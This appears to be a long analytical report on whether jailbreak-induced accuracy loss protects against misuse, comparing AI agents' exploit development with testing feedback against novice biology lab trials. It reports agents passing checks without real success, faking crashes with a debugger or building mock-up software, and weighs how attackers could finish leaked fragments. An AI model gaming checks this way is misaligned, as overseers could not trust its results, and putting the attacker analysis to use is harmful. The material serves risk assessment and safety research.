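An older experiment found much smaller losses. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) gave agents malicious tasks that required two to eight simulated tools. A jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the tasks it didn't refuse, compared with 82% on similar harmless tasks. For GPT-4o, the scores were 84.2% and 89.9%. But the tasks were fairly easy, and the comparison used a single jailbreak.

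Length alone could explain part of the difference, because small losses compound. If each step of a ten-step answer is as reliable as Opus 4.6's answers to the graduate-level science questions, all ten steps are right 45% of the time without a jailbreak (0.924¹⁰) and 26% of the time with one (0.873¹⁰). A relative loss of 5.5% on each step becomes a loss of 43% on the whole answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that errors compound this way, but they did not test it.

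### What a smaller tax saves

In that example, the holder needs an average of 3.9 pass-or-fail tests with the jailbreak and 2.2 without it, so the tax adds 1.7 tests. A better jailbreak that removed the tax would save an attacker working on software less than two minutes if each test takes one minute, but would save someone in a laboratory about five weeks if each test takes three weeks.

The same calculation for Haiku 4.5 shows how much protection a large tax can give. The average number of tests needed rises from 79 to about 12,000. If each test takes one minute, testing takes eight days instead of an hour and a quarter. If each test takes three weeks, the total rises from four and a half years to nearly 700 years.

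Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not argue that a model is safe to release by counting on jailbreaks to make its answers less accurate. That seems right for short questions. Jailbreaks may still reduce accuracy considerably on long tasks, but a developer would have to measure the loss for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

The model's ordinary mistakes may give more protection than the jailbreak tax does. If each of ten steps were only as reliable as Opus 4.6's answers about laboratory protocols, the holder would need about 57 tests, or more than three years at three weeks per test, even though the jailbreak did not lower accuracy. This estimate is probably too high, since test writers tend to pick hard questions and many steps in a real procedure are routine. Ordinary mistakes also become rarer as models improve.

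### How well multiple-choice questions represent a leak

In the newer study, Anthropic researchers tested only their own company's models, though they expect the trend to hold for other companies' models. Anthropic might like to count the tax as a safeguard, so the researchers are unlikely to have understated it deliberately, although their conclusion also makes the company's models look robust. They withheld the full text of the jailbreaks to prevent misuse, so outsiders would find it hard to repeat the experiment exactly.

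Both main studies used harmless questions, on the assumption that the losses carry over to harmful ones. Multiple-choice tests also understate the loss, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. On the graduate-level science questions, where guessing scores about 25%, Haiku 4.5 lost 39% of its accuracy but 64% of its margin over guessing. Correcting for guessing makes little difference for Opus 4.6, whose loss rises from 5.5% to 7.6%.

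A leaked answer is usually free text, which can fail by being vague. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, sorted the responses of four older models to 200 harmful requests. Among the failures, unhelpful answers with too little detail were common and factually wrong ones were rare. Their method may undercount wrong answers, because it checked for detail first and classed answers that were both vague and wrong as vague. Multiple-choice questions can't detect vagueness, since the model has to pick a definite option. A vague answer leaves its holder with an incomplete fragment, which may contain nothing specific enough to test.

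Grading free text is difficult too. Liu and colleagues found that a widely used grading method based on GPT-4 gave jailbreak success rates about 27 percentage points higher than human judges did. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that keyword-based grading caught 10.5% of the mistakes planted in chemistry answers, while a more careful method caught 50.9%. Anthropic used the keyword approach to judge how much its classifiers had leaked, so its results are better evidence of how detailed the leaked answers were than of whether they would have worked.

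## Experiments on exploit code with and without testing

Researchers can measure how much testing helps an AI model write exploit code by showing the model its test results in one experiment and withholding them in another.

In the main experiments, researchers gave AI models software flaws, almost all already public, and counted how often the models produced working code. None of these experiments started from a leaked answer, but they show what a model can do with unfinished or faulty exploit code once it can test it. This also shows roughly what someone with a leaked fragment could do with that model's help.

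### The test loop and its proofs of success

The AI model writes the exploit, runs it against a private copy of the vulnerable software, reads the output and revises the code. It repeats this until a check confirms success or the budget runs out. An AI model that can run commands and act on the results is called an agent.

How researchers check an exploit depends on the flaw. For memory errors, they use a crash detector, a build of the program that stops and reports any forbidden use of memory. A careful check also runs the same input on the patched program, which should not crash. Code that passes is called a proof of concept. It shows that the flaw is real but may fall well short of a usable attack. To prove more, researchers hide a random string, called a flag, where only an intruder could read it. For smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, the proof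 can be an unauthorised change in a balance.

AI models sometimes pass these checks without attacking anything. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found four cases in which agents faked a crash with a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting or changing its memory. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) found that agents sometimes built a mock-up of the vulnerable software when they failed to install it. These false passes would also mislead an attacker.

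Some results that researchers reject would still be useful to an attacker. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, captured 226 flags on the ExploitGym benchmark. Only 157 counted, because the model had captured the others through a different flaw from the one in the task.

### Taking the feedback away

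Ullah and colleagues built CVE-GENIE, a system that recreates flaws from the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Some agents install the vulnerable software, others write an exploit and a check that it works, and "critic" agents review the work and send back corrections. CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. In an earlier project that Ullah and colleagues cite, security experts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or about ten hours each.

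They then ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its contribution. They used 15 flaws that the full system had reproduced consistently. Without its feedback loops, CVE-GENIE reproduced five. Without the critic that reviewed the final check, it reproduced eight, but it also wrongly accepted about as many failed attempts. A single agent with the same tools reproduced none.

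The fall from 15 to five is too large to be due to chance, but the choice of cases exaggerates it. The full system had succeeded on all 15, so the score could only fall. Removing the loops also removed the second attempts they allowed. The agents could presumably still see the output of commands they ran within a single attempt, so the ablation measures the value of repeated correction, which is less than the value of all testing.

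Some of that correction went into setting up the vulnerable software rather than writing the exploit. In a trial on 60 flaws, CVE-GENIE's agents correctly installed the software in only 32 cases, and wrote valid exploits for 16 of those. Building a private copy is part of the work of testing for an attacker too, but they do it only once per target.

*Prompt to Pwn* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on smart contracts. Its system, ReX, sends errors and failed test results back to the AI model. ReX succeeded 27% of the time when the model had one turn and 58% when it had up to four. Success rose from 42% to 59% for arithmetic errors, and from 12% to 39% for flaws that depend on manipulating time.

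Xiao and colleagues do not name the model behind these figures, and the 71% they give for one type of flaw after four turns is higher than any of their five models scored on that type in the main results. Four turns also give the model more attempts. If all the contracts were equally hard and the attempts were independent, at least one of four fresh attempts without feedback would have succeeded 72% of the time (1 − 0.73⁴), compared with 58% for four turns with feedback. Contracts differ in difficulty, so the true figure for fresh attempts would be lower, perhaps much lower. Without a test of fresh attempts, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the error messages. The programming experiment by Yen and colleagues did include fresh attempts, and feedback clearly did better.

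### When richer feedback adds little

Pu and colleagues tested a harder target, the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They gave agents the patches for 100 flaws that people had already exploited in a Google reward programme, and asked for code that would crash an unpatched copy. GPT-5.1 Codex Max succeeded on 56% of the flaws and took 19 minutes and cost $4.02 per flaw on average. GPT-5.1 Codex succeeded on 47%, with averages of 34 minutes and $4.66.

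The agents relied on testing. Only six of the stronger model's 56 successes came from the first version of the code it tried, and its successes took about five versions on average.

Yet removing the debugger made almost no difference. The stronger model's success rate fell by one percentage point, and the weaker model's did not change. A one-point drop is well within ordinary variation, since the stronger model's rate fell from 56% to 52% when Pu and colleagues repeated the original experiment.

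The agents still had some feedback, however, because they could read the kernel's messages, including reports from a crash detector. The ablation therefore compares good feedback with slightly better feedback, so it is not evidence that an agent could do without testing.

The agents used the debugger, but it helped little. In all 29 failed cases in which the stronger model had set the debugger to pause at a certain point in the kernel's code, the program reached that point, so the agents could usually get to the relevant code but did not know how to make it fail. Pu and colleagues also examined ten of the successes and found that the debugger had mostly confirmed ideas that were already right.

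They then studied 13 flaws that the agents never reproduced under any conditions and for which a human expert had published an explanation. In eight cases the agents had misunderstood the cause of the flaw. In two they could not get the timing right, and in three the test environment was at fault. In one of the eight, the agents concluded that the flaw damaged a kind of data object mentioned in the patch, but it actually damaged a related object that the patch didn't mention. The agents kept trying to damage the wrong object, and the failed tests showed only that they had not yet succeeded.

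Extra attempts did not solve this either. Two runs of the stronger model together reproduced 63 of the 100 flaws, a third run on the remaining flaws added one more, and further runs added none. If the 44 failures in the first run had been bad luck, later runs would have kept reproducing some of those flaws. This is the problem of repeated errors from the repair model.

Fuzzers can reproduce software flaws with very little understanding of the code because they run huge numbers of tests. A fuzzer feeds automatically varied inputs to its target until something breaks. SyzDirect, an advanced fuzzer that steers its inputs towards the patched code, reproduced 42 of 100 kernel flaws in its developers' evaluation, and its successes took 11.7 hours on average. Pu and colleagues' agents reproduced 57 of the 85 flaws from that set that they could still rebuild, and their successes took 17 minutes.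 The comparison is a little unfair because of the 15 missing flaws, but it suggests that an AI model's understanding mainly reduces the number of tests needed. A fuzzer can partly make up for lacking that understanding when each test takes almost no effort.

### Which errors a message can repair

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested the repair step on its own in *PentestEval*. They collected 36 exploits that would not run because of syntax errors (mistakes in the code's grammar). They gave nine AI models the faulty code and the error message, and allowed up to five rounds of revision. On average, the models repaired 62% of the exploits and took about two and a half rounds per repair. These were old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.7, and newer ones would presumably do better.

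But a repair counted as a success if the code ran, whether or not the attack worked, and those are very different things. When the same models wrote exploits from scratch, 69% ran without syntax errors and only 26% had the intended effect. (Yang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the 26% is a share of all the exploits or only of those that ran. On either reading, most of the exploits that ran did not work.)

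Nearly half of the failed exploits lacked required parameters, the values an attack has to supply. In about a third, the model had changed or dropped unusual characters the attack depended on, apparently because they looked like typing mistakes. Others referred to files that did not exist or misused a security tool.

Some of these faults are easier to notice than others. A missing file or an unsupported option normally produces an error message that names it. A request with an altered character may produce no response, because the target accepts it as ordinary input. The holder then knows no more about what went wrong than the laboratory worker whose cells did not grow, but can try again within seconds.

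The smart contract experiment fits this pattern. Of the failed attempts that Xiao and colleagues classified, 42% had syntax errors and 33% had faults in the test code that the model had to write alongside the exploit. Only 10% came from faulty reasoning about the contract. Most of the failures were therefore the kind that error messages describe well. Xiao and colleagues also note that the first attempt often contained a plausible plan with one or two details wrong.

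CVE-GENIE's agents usually fixed a minor fault, such as an incomplete check, after one round of criticism. Fundamental faults in the installation, such as a mock-up in place of the real software, remained after five rounds. Ullah and colleagues concluded that more than one round of criticism at the installation and exploit stages was a waste of money.

### What a hint adds

If misunderstanding the flaw is the main obstacle, a hint about the flaw should help more than a better debugger, and in the Linux experiment it did. Each patch came with a short message from the programmer who wrote it. When Pu and colleagues removed these messages and left only the changed code, the stronger model's success rate fell from 56% to 39%, and the other model's fell from 47% to 36%. The messages seldom contained instructions for triggering the flaw. Most only noted that a flaw existed, perhaps with a little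 context.

Ullah and colleagues removed information from the same 15 easy cases used in their ablation. With up to three attempts at each flaw, CVE-GENIE reproduced 10 of the 15 without the patch, 11 without the published security advisory, and 9 with only the short description from the catalogue. A sentence or two of description was therefore often enough, at least for easy flaws, although the system took longer and cost more to run.

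The results are less clear on a newer, harder benchmark. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents real programs as compiled machine instructions, without the readable source code. Each task included the vulnerable version and the patched one. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers also tried adding a written description of the flaw. With the description, Kimi K3 triggered 70% of the flaws, up from 64%, and completed one exploit. GPT-5.6 triggered 86% with the description, down from 90%, and exploited 20%, down from 24%. These differences amount to two or three tasks out of 50 and could easily be chance.

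The descriptions probably gave GPT-5.6 little help. It could already find and trigger nine in ten of the flaws, and an attacker who knows what a flaw is still has to work out how to exploit it.

The patched program was a more useful hint. On 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 triggered 11 flaws when it had only the vulnerable version and 18 when it had both. Its exploits rose from two to five, though these numbers are too small to be sure of the difference, and its average cost fell from $36.59 to $31.42 per task. Comparing the two versions narrows the search by showing where the programmers made changes. Having both also improves the test, because an input that crashes only the old version has almost certainly hit the right flaw. A written description also narrows the search but doesn't improve the test.

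Expert decisions can help even more. Yang and colleagues ran a pipeline of GPT-4o steps against 12 vulnerable web systems, most of which required combining several weaknesses in the right order. The pipeline succeeded in 31% of runs when the model chose which weakness to attack next, and in 67% when experts made that choice. The model still had to write and repair the exploits. For a model of that kind, having only a leaked attack plan might be more useful than having only leaked code.

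### From a crash to a working attack

Most of the successes so far were proofs of concept, and many were only crashes. An attacker usually wants to steal data or take control of the machine. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured the gap between these successes and what an attacker wants.

The experiment used 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, with its normal defences switched on. It divided an exploit into 16 separately checked abilities in five tiers. The agent first has to reach the faulty code and trigger the flaw. It then has to gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage, and extend that control beyond the barrier. The top tier ends with running code of the attacker's choice. Each agent received the patch and could take up to 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one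 action. It could submit its work for checking as often as it liked, and each check took seconds at most.

Mythos Preview triggered 37 of the flaws and used 18 of them to run its own code. The eight publicly available models also triggered many flaws, but none completed an exploit in the main experiment. GPT-5.5 came closest, and it completed one when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report a total of 21 of 41 for Mythos Preview, which includes a second set of runs in which the agents received reminders to keep working. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, and the benchmark's creators checked the results.

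The table sets these results beside those of the newer models that Wijayadi and colleagues tested.

| Experiment | Model | Flaws triggered | Exploits completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Brumley, 41 flaws in V8 | Mythos Preview | 90% | 44% |
| Lee and Brumley, 41 flaws in V8 | GPT-5.5 | 66% | 0% |
| Lee and Brumley, 41 flaws in V8 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 0% |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, 100 flaws in compiled programs | GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
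| Wijayadi and colleagues, 100 flaws in compiled programs | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, 100 flaws in compiled programs | Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

The two experiments are not directly comparable. V8 has much stronger defences than most of the compiled programs, while Lee and Brumley's agents could read the source code. Within each experiment, though, the models differed far more in how many exploits they completed than in how many flaws they triggered. Claude Opus 5 triggered almost as many flaws as GPT-5.6 but completed less than a third as many exploits.

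A lack of tests can't explain this. On V8, the weaker agents could check their work without limit, and they stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left. Even Mythos Preview needed far more work for the later stages. In its successful runs, it typically gained some control inside the sandbox within about 40 turns but took between 110 and 200 turns to run its own code.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) most closely matches the situation of someone who holds a leaked fragment. It gave agents 898 tasks, each starting with a description of a flaw and an input that triggered it, so the first part of the work had already been done correctly. The agents had two hours to turn the input into an exploit, with standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%) and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15 (2%).

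Dividing the total estimated cost by the number of successes gives about $260 per exploit for GPT-5.5 and $1,300 for Opus 4.6. A similar calculation for Mythos Preview on V8 gives about $1,400 per flaw exploited. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of those V8 flaws. These estimates apply to an attacker who doesn't mind which flaw they exploit. Someone who needs to exploit one particular flaw would probably fail, and more attempts would help only up to a point. On 20 of the compiled programs, GPT-5.6 exploited an average of 12% with one attempt, 20% with two and 25% with three.

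### What cheap testing can finish

A fragment is easiest to finish when its plan is sound but its code is clumsy. Error messages identify most of the faults, and even a weak model can correct them in a few rounds. If a jailbreak damages an answer only in this way, the protection is brief.

Testing is still useful when the plan itself is wrong, because the holder can learn with little effort that the exploit doesn't work. But the holder then needs a better plan, and the Linux results suggest that an AI model that misinterprets a flaw tends to keep misinterpreting it. Getting a better plan takes a better model, a human expert or a good hint.

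Only the most capable models can turn a fragment that merely triggers a flaw into a working exploit. The repair model helps explain why. If each new version of the hardest step had a 1% chance of being right, the holder would need 100 versions on average, which would take under two hours at one minute per test. If the chance is close to zero for the model they are using, no practical amount of testing is enough. This seems to have been the case for the weaker models on V8. Reasoning also matters. GPT-5.6 could run the same tests with its reasoning switched off, but it exploited none of 20 compiled programs, compared with five at maximum reasoning.

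This affects which leaks from a well-guarded model matter most. Wang and colleagues and Wijayadi and colleagues ran their main experiments with the models' safeguards disabled, but a real attacker would have to get each difficult stage past those safeguards or switch to a weaker model. A leak of only the easy first stage gives the attacker something a weak model could have produced. If a strong model leaks the one stage that weak models can't manage, however, a weak model and a few hours of testing might supply the rest. None of these experiments combined a strong model's leaked output with a weak model's work, which would be a natural next test.

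The boundary between easy and difficult stages is also moving fast, as verifier's law predicts. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the strongest models in February could barely develop exploits, even with most defences disabled. They expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months.

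## Laboratory trials with novices in biology

Researchers could withhold test results from an AI model writing exploits and measure the difference, but nobody seems to have tried this with people in a wet lab. The closest evidence comes from trials that gave beginners real laboratory tasks, with or without AI models, and counted how many succeeded. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials.

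### Eight weeks without a teacher

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, or 156 hours in total.

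The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial resembles a complete leak more than a partial one. The answers would have contained the models' ordinary mistakes, but probably not the loss of accuracy that jailbreaking can cause (the "jailbreak tax").

The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA. The middle three formed a "core sequence" that stood in for the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic code. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate from one another.

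Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a procedure themselves and choose materials from a stock list that included items they did not need. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, so only time limited the number of tests. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

### Little difference in who finished

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about 76% of the time.

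Both groups did much worse than expected. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%.

The models may have helped with cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive. In the model group 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% in the internet group (P = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the model group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded (P = 0.025). These P values are from one-sided tests, which check only whether the models raised success. Tests that also allowed for the models lowering success would roughly double them.

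Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in an analysis added after the trial. They estimated that the models would make a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, all except the last step of DNA assembly. (In a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps within a task are not independent. Anyone who reaches step five has passed steps one to four, so the same few people can put their group ahead at several steps in a row.

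### Attempts and waiting times

The trial also recorded how many attempts people needed and how long they took. The table gives the median number of attempts among those who succeeded and the time by which half of all participants in each group had succeeded.

| Task | Succeeded, internet | Succeeded, with models | Attempts, internet | Attempts, with models | Half had succeeded, internet | Half had succeeded, with models |
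|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 8 | 5 | 3 days | 2 days |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 4 | 3 | 45 days | 31 days |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 2 | 2 | Never | Never |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 2 | 2 | Never | Never |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 2 | 2 | Never | Never |

Measuring liquids was the task in the trial most like running a program. People could fail several times and still succeed within the first few days, and about four in five did. On the three hardest tasks, most people never succeeded, and those who did typically needed only two attempts. The repair model predicts this pattern when tests become slower. However, the slower tasks were also more complicated and the last of them started late, so the pattern doesn't show that slow testing caused the failures.

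In cell culture, the models' help seems to have saved people about one attempt. The model group succeeded about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02), with non-finishers' time counted up to the end of the trial.

### A one-day test that few people passed

DNA assembly is the task most relevant to testing because its final check was fast and detailed. Every day, participants could send up to four samples of each of their two products for sequencing and get the results within 24 hours. They could then compare the results with the target to see exactly which letters of the DNA were wrong. Yet only 12 people in the model group and 14 in the internet group finished the task.

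Some of the problems arose before testing. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but reached a correct request at about the same rate.

Most participants never had a nearly correct product to examine. Only 22 people in the model group (28.6%) and 18 in the internet group (23.7%) made at least one product with few enough errors to count as an interim success. If a procedure yields no DNA, there is nothing to sequence. When there is a sequencing result, it shows what is wrong with the product, but the participant still has to work out whether the cause was a badly chosen ingredient, a wrong step or clumsy handling. So even this excellent test did less to locate the fault than a good error message does for a programmer.

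Among people who reached the interim standard, 14 of 18 in the internet group went on to finish, compared with 12 of 22 in the model group. The models might have helped less with the final corrections than with getting started, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Delay or diagnosis?

Participants had about 44 days for DNA assembly, enough for six rounds if each took a week, and they could work on other tasks while they waited. A one-day wait for sequencing can't have used up much of that time. But the cycle of assembling, growing and checking DNA takes longer than the sequencing alone, so delay could still have mattered.

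The attempt counts don't settle the question, because two very different explanations fit them. In the first, everyone has time for three attempts, each with a 6% chance of success. About 17% of people would succeed (1 − 0.94³), typically on the second attempt. In the second, 17% of people have a 40% chance on each attempt, and everyone else has no chance because they have misunderstood something basic. Given enough time, 17% would again succeed, typically on the second attempt.

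If faster testing allowed 30 attempts instead of three, 84% of people would succeed in the first case (1 − 0.94³⁰), but the share would stay at 17% in the second. Knowing how many attempts the people who failed had made would help to distinguish the two cases, but the published medians cover only those who succeeded.

Other results in the trial favour the second explanation, at least in part. Success was concentrated in a few people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and DNA assembly had completed the core sequence. Nine of the people who attended nearly every session did so, compared with the four or five who would have if success at one task had been unrelated to success at the other. People who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning also did better at cell culture. A difference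 of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top sixth, went with nearly double the odds of success. Previous biology experience made no clear difference, though few participants had much.

This suggests that some people were better at finding out what had gone wrong, although they might also have been more careful or more persistent. Poor diagnosis and wrong starting choices probably stopped more people at DNA assembly than the wait for results did. In cell culture, where using the models saved an attempt and about six days, time may have mattered more.

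### When the advice is wrong too

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the think tank RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. They report that the models often gave incorrect advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of joining them. They conclude that more than a lack of tacit knowledge held the novices back.

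When a participant's experiment failed, bad advice and poor technique were therefore both plausible causes, much as they are for the unskilled worker in the repair model.

Between week two and week eight, the model group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Perhaps the model group had slowly learned from failed experiments that the advice was unreliable. Hong and colleagues point out that beginners may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question.

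Participants in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like, so a beginner can roughly check their own work against it.

### A pilot with a check every day

In a similar earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Five used only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The work took three days, and each day's work was checked, mostly by whether bacteria had grown overnight. Anyone who failed could try once more.

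| Result | Internet (5 people) | Internet and ChatGPT (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all three days at the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Passed all three days within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Had made the protein | 2 | 3 |

With five people in each group, these differences provide almost no evidence about the value of ChatGPT. The pilot is more useful as evidence about testing. With a second attempt, the number of people who completed all three days rose from four to seven. The daily checks also helped locate the fault. Of the six people who failed the first time, five had passed the first day and failed the second, so they knew roughly where to look. Two of them seem to have repeated only the later days.

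But two of the seven people who passed every daily check had not made the protein. Only a separate chemical analysis at the end revealed this. Bacterial growth was only an indirect sign that the protein had been made, so someone without the final analysis would have believed that the procedure had worked.

The larger trial provides some weak evidence of the opposite mistake, which is counting successes as failures. In the model group, 14 people met the final standard for virus production but only ten met the interim one, so at least four people who succeeded would have looked like failures at the interim check. But the two checks measured different things, and the researchers lowered the final standard after the trial, though before they knew who belonged to which group.

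ChatGPT also gave the volunteers at Los Alamos wrong advice. It invented details about the specific equipment they were using, which caused a lot of confusion. The pilot's researchers recommend that future trials record the number and type of mistakes at every stage instead of relying on a final pass or fail. Such data would have helped explain the DNA assembly results.

### The same generation of models on a computer

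Models of the same generation helped novices far more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult tasks of this kind, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use only the internet, and others could also use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

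Access to models raised novices' accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1%, and experts without AI 22.2%.

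A fair comparison requires odds ratios for the laboratory results too. By this measure, the models helped most with cell culture, where the odds ratio was about 1.8.

The novices on the computer could not test their answers, and they judged them poorly. When novices with models said they were 100% confident, their average accuracy was only about 45%. Of the novices with models, 83% had tried to verify the models' output, for example by looking it up elsewhere. Yet the models alone often scored higher than the people who used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the novices sometimes rejected correct answers. If so, a novice's judgement is a poor substitute for a physical test and may even make an answer worse.

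The one clear exception to the models' benefit was a long task on designing virus experiments, in which novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, a difference that could be chance. The models may not have helped because their main contribution would have been finding the key published paper, which the researchers had given to everyone. The result also needs some caution because the instructions to participants omitted part of the task by mistake.

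### What the contrast can show

Physical testing is the obvious difference between the two studies, but it may not explain the whole gap between their results. Both studies used models from about the same time and people with little relevant experience, but only one group had to get experiments to work in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues interpret their results as a warning that tests on a computer may overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory.

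But the studies differ in other ways. Many of the computer questions were multiple choice, while participants in the laboratory started with a goal and an empty bench. The computer study also scored each question separately, whereas in the laboratory a wrong choice of materials on the first day could ruin all the later work.

That second difference could hide a large benefit even if carrying out the work were effortless. Suppose someone needs correct answers to three questions as hard as those in the computer study. At 5% accuracy they succeed about once in 8,000 tries, and at 17% about once in 200. The model improves their chances almost 40-fold, but in a trial with 77 people per group, probably nobody in either group would succeed.

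The contrast shows that better answers don't automatically lead to better laboratory results, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models. It doesn't show how much of the loss comes from slow tests, uninformative failures, poor manual skill or wrong answers early in the procedure. Zhang and colleagues call the step from digital tasks to the wet lab an urgent open question.

They also suggest that a plausible wrong answer might deter a misuser more than a refusal, because the misuser would waste time on it, whereas a refusal would prompt them to look elsewhere. Their study didn't test this directly. The repair model implies that wrong answers would be a better deterrent in a laboratory than in software.

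### Newer models

The models in these trials are now old. Images published with the analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues show that a 2026 model recommended the correct DNA fragments and method where a 2025 model had chosen wrongly, and that the accuracy of advice rose between the two years. With more accurate advice, a beginner would have one fewer possible cause to check when an experiment failed. A new trial could therefore find a larger benefit even if laboratory work were no faster.

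AI models still struggle to choose the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and had them decide what to do next. The researchers graded the agents on how well they matched the laboratory's actual decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, and short hints similarly helped the agents that were trying to crash the Linux kernel. A laboratory's actual decision is not always the best one, so the scores may understate the agents' ability.

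A report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found a similar imbalance among professional scientists, who use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. One reason, according to Zitnik (2026) in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, is that each biomedical test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question, which matches the repair model.

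Four new frontier models came out during the 2025 novice trial, and no repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published yet. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposes running such trials about every six months. One of its researchers helped run the 2025 trial.

### How far the results reach

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its results make a very large effect unlikely for these novices and models, but they don't show that the effect was zero.

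Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for someone attempting misuse. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, so nobody had to buy anything, build a workspace or avoid attention. They also simplified some tasks, and nobody had to connect them into one project. Other features made the work harder. Participants worked only in four-hour sessions and could not ask another person for help. They also had to stop after eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker could continue. The Los Alamos researchers imagine someone with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, who would make about 100 attempts on average if none succeeded.

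Neither laboratory trial included experts. METR argues that trials with expert teams are essential but much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define. A leaked fragment might help an expert more than a novice, even if the expert needs less of it, because an expert learns more from each failed test and could repair the fragment in fewer attempts. But an expert might have been able to do the work without the leak.

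In a companion study, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit. They expected the risk to rise less than the benefit, presumably because other obstacles would remain.

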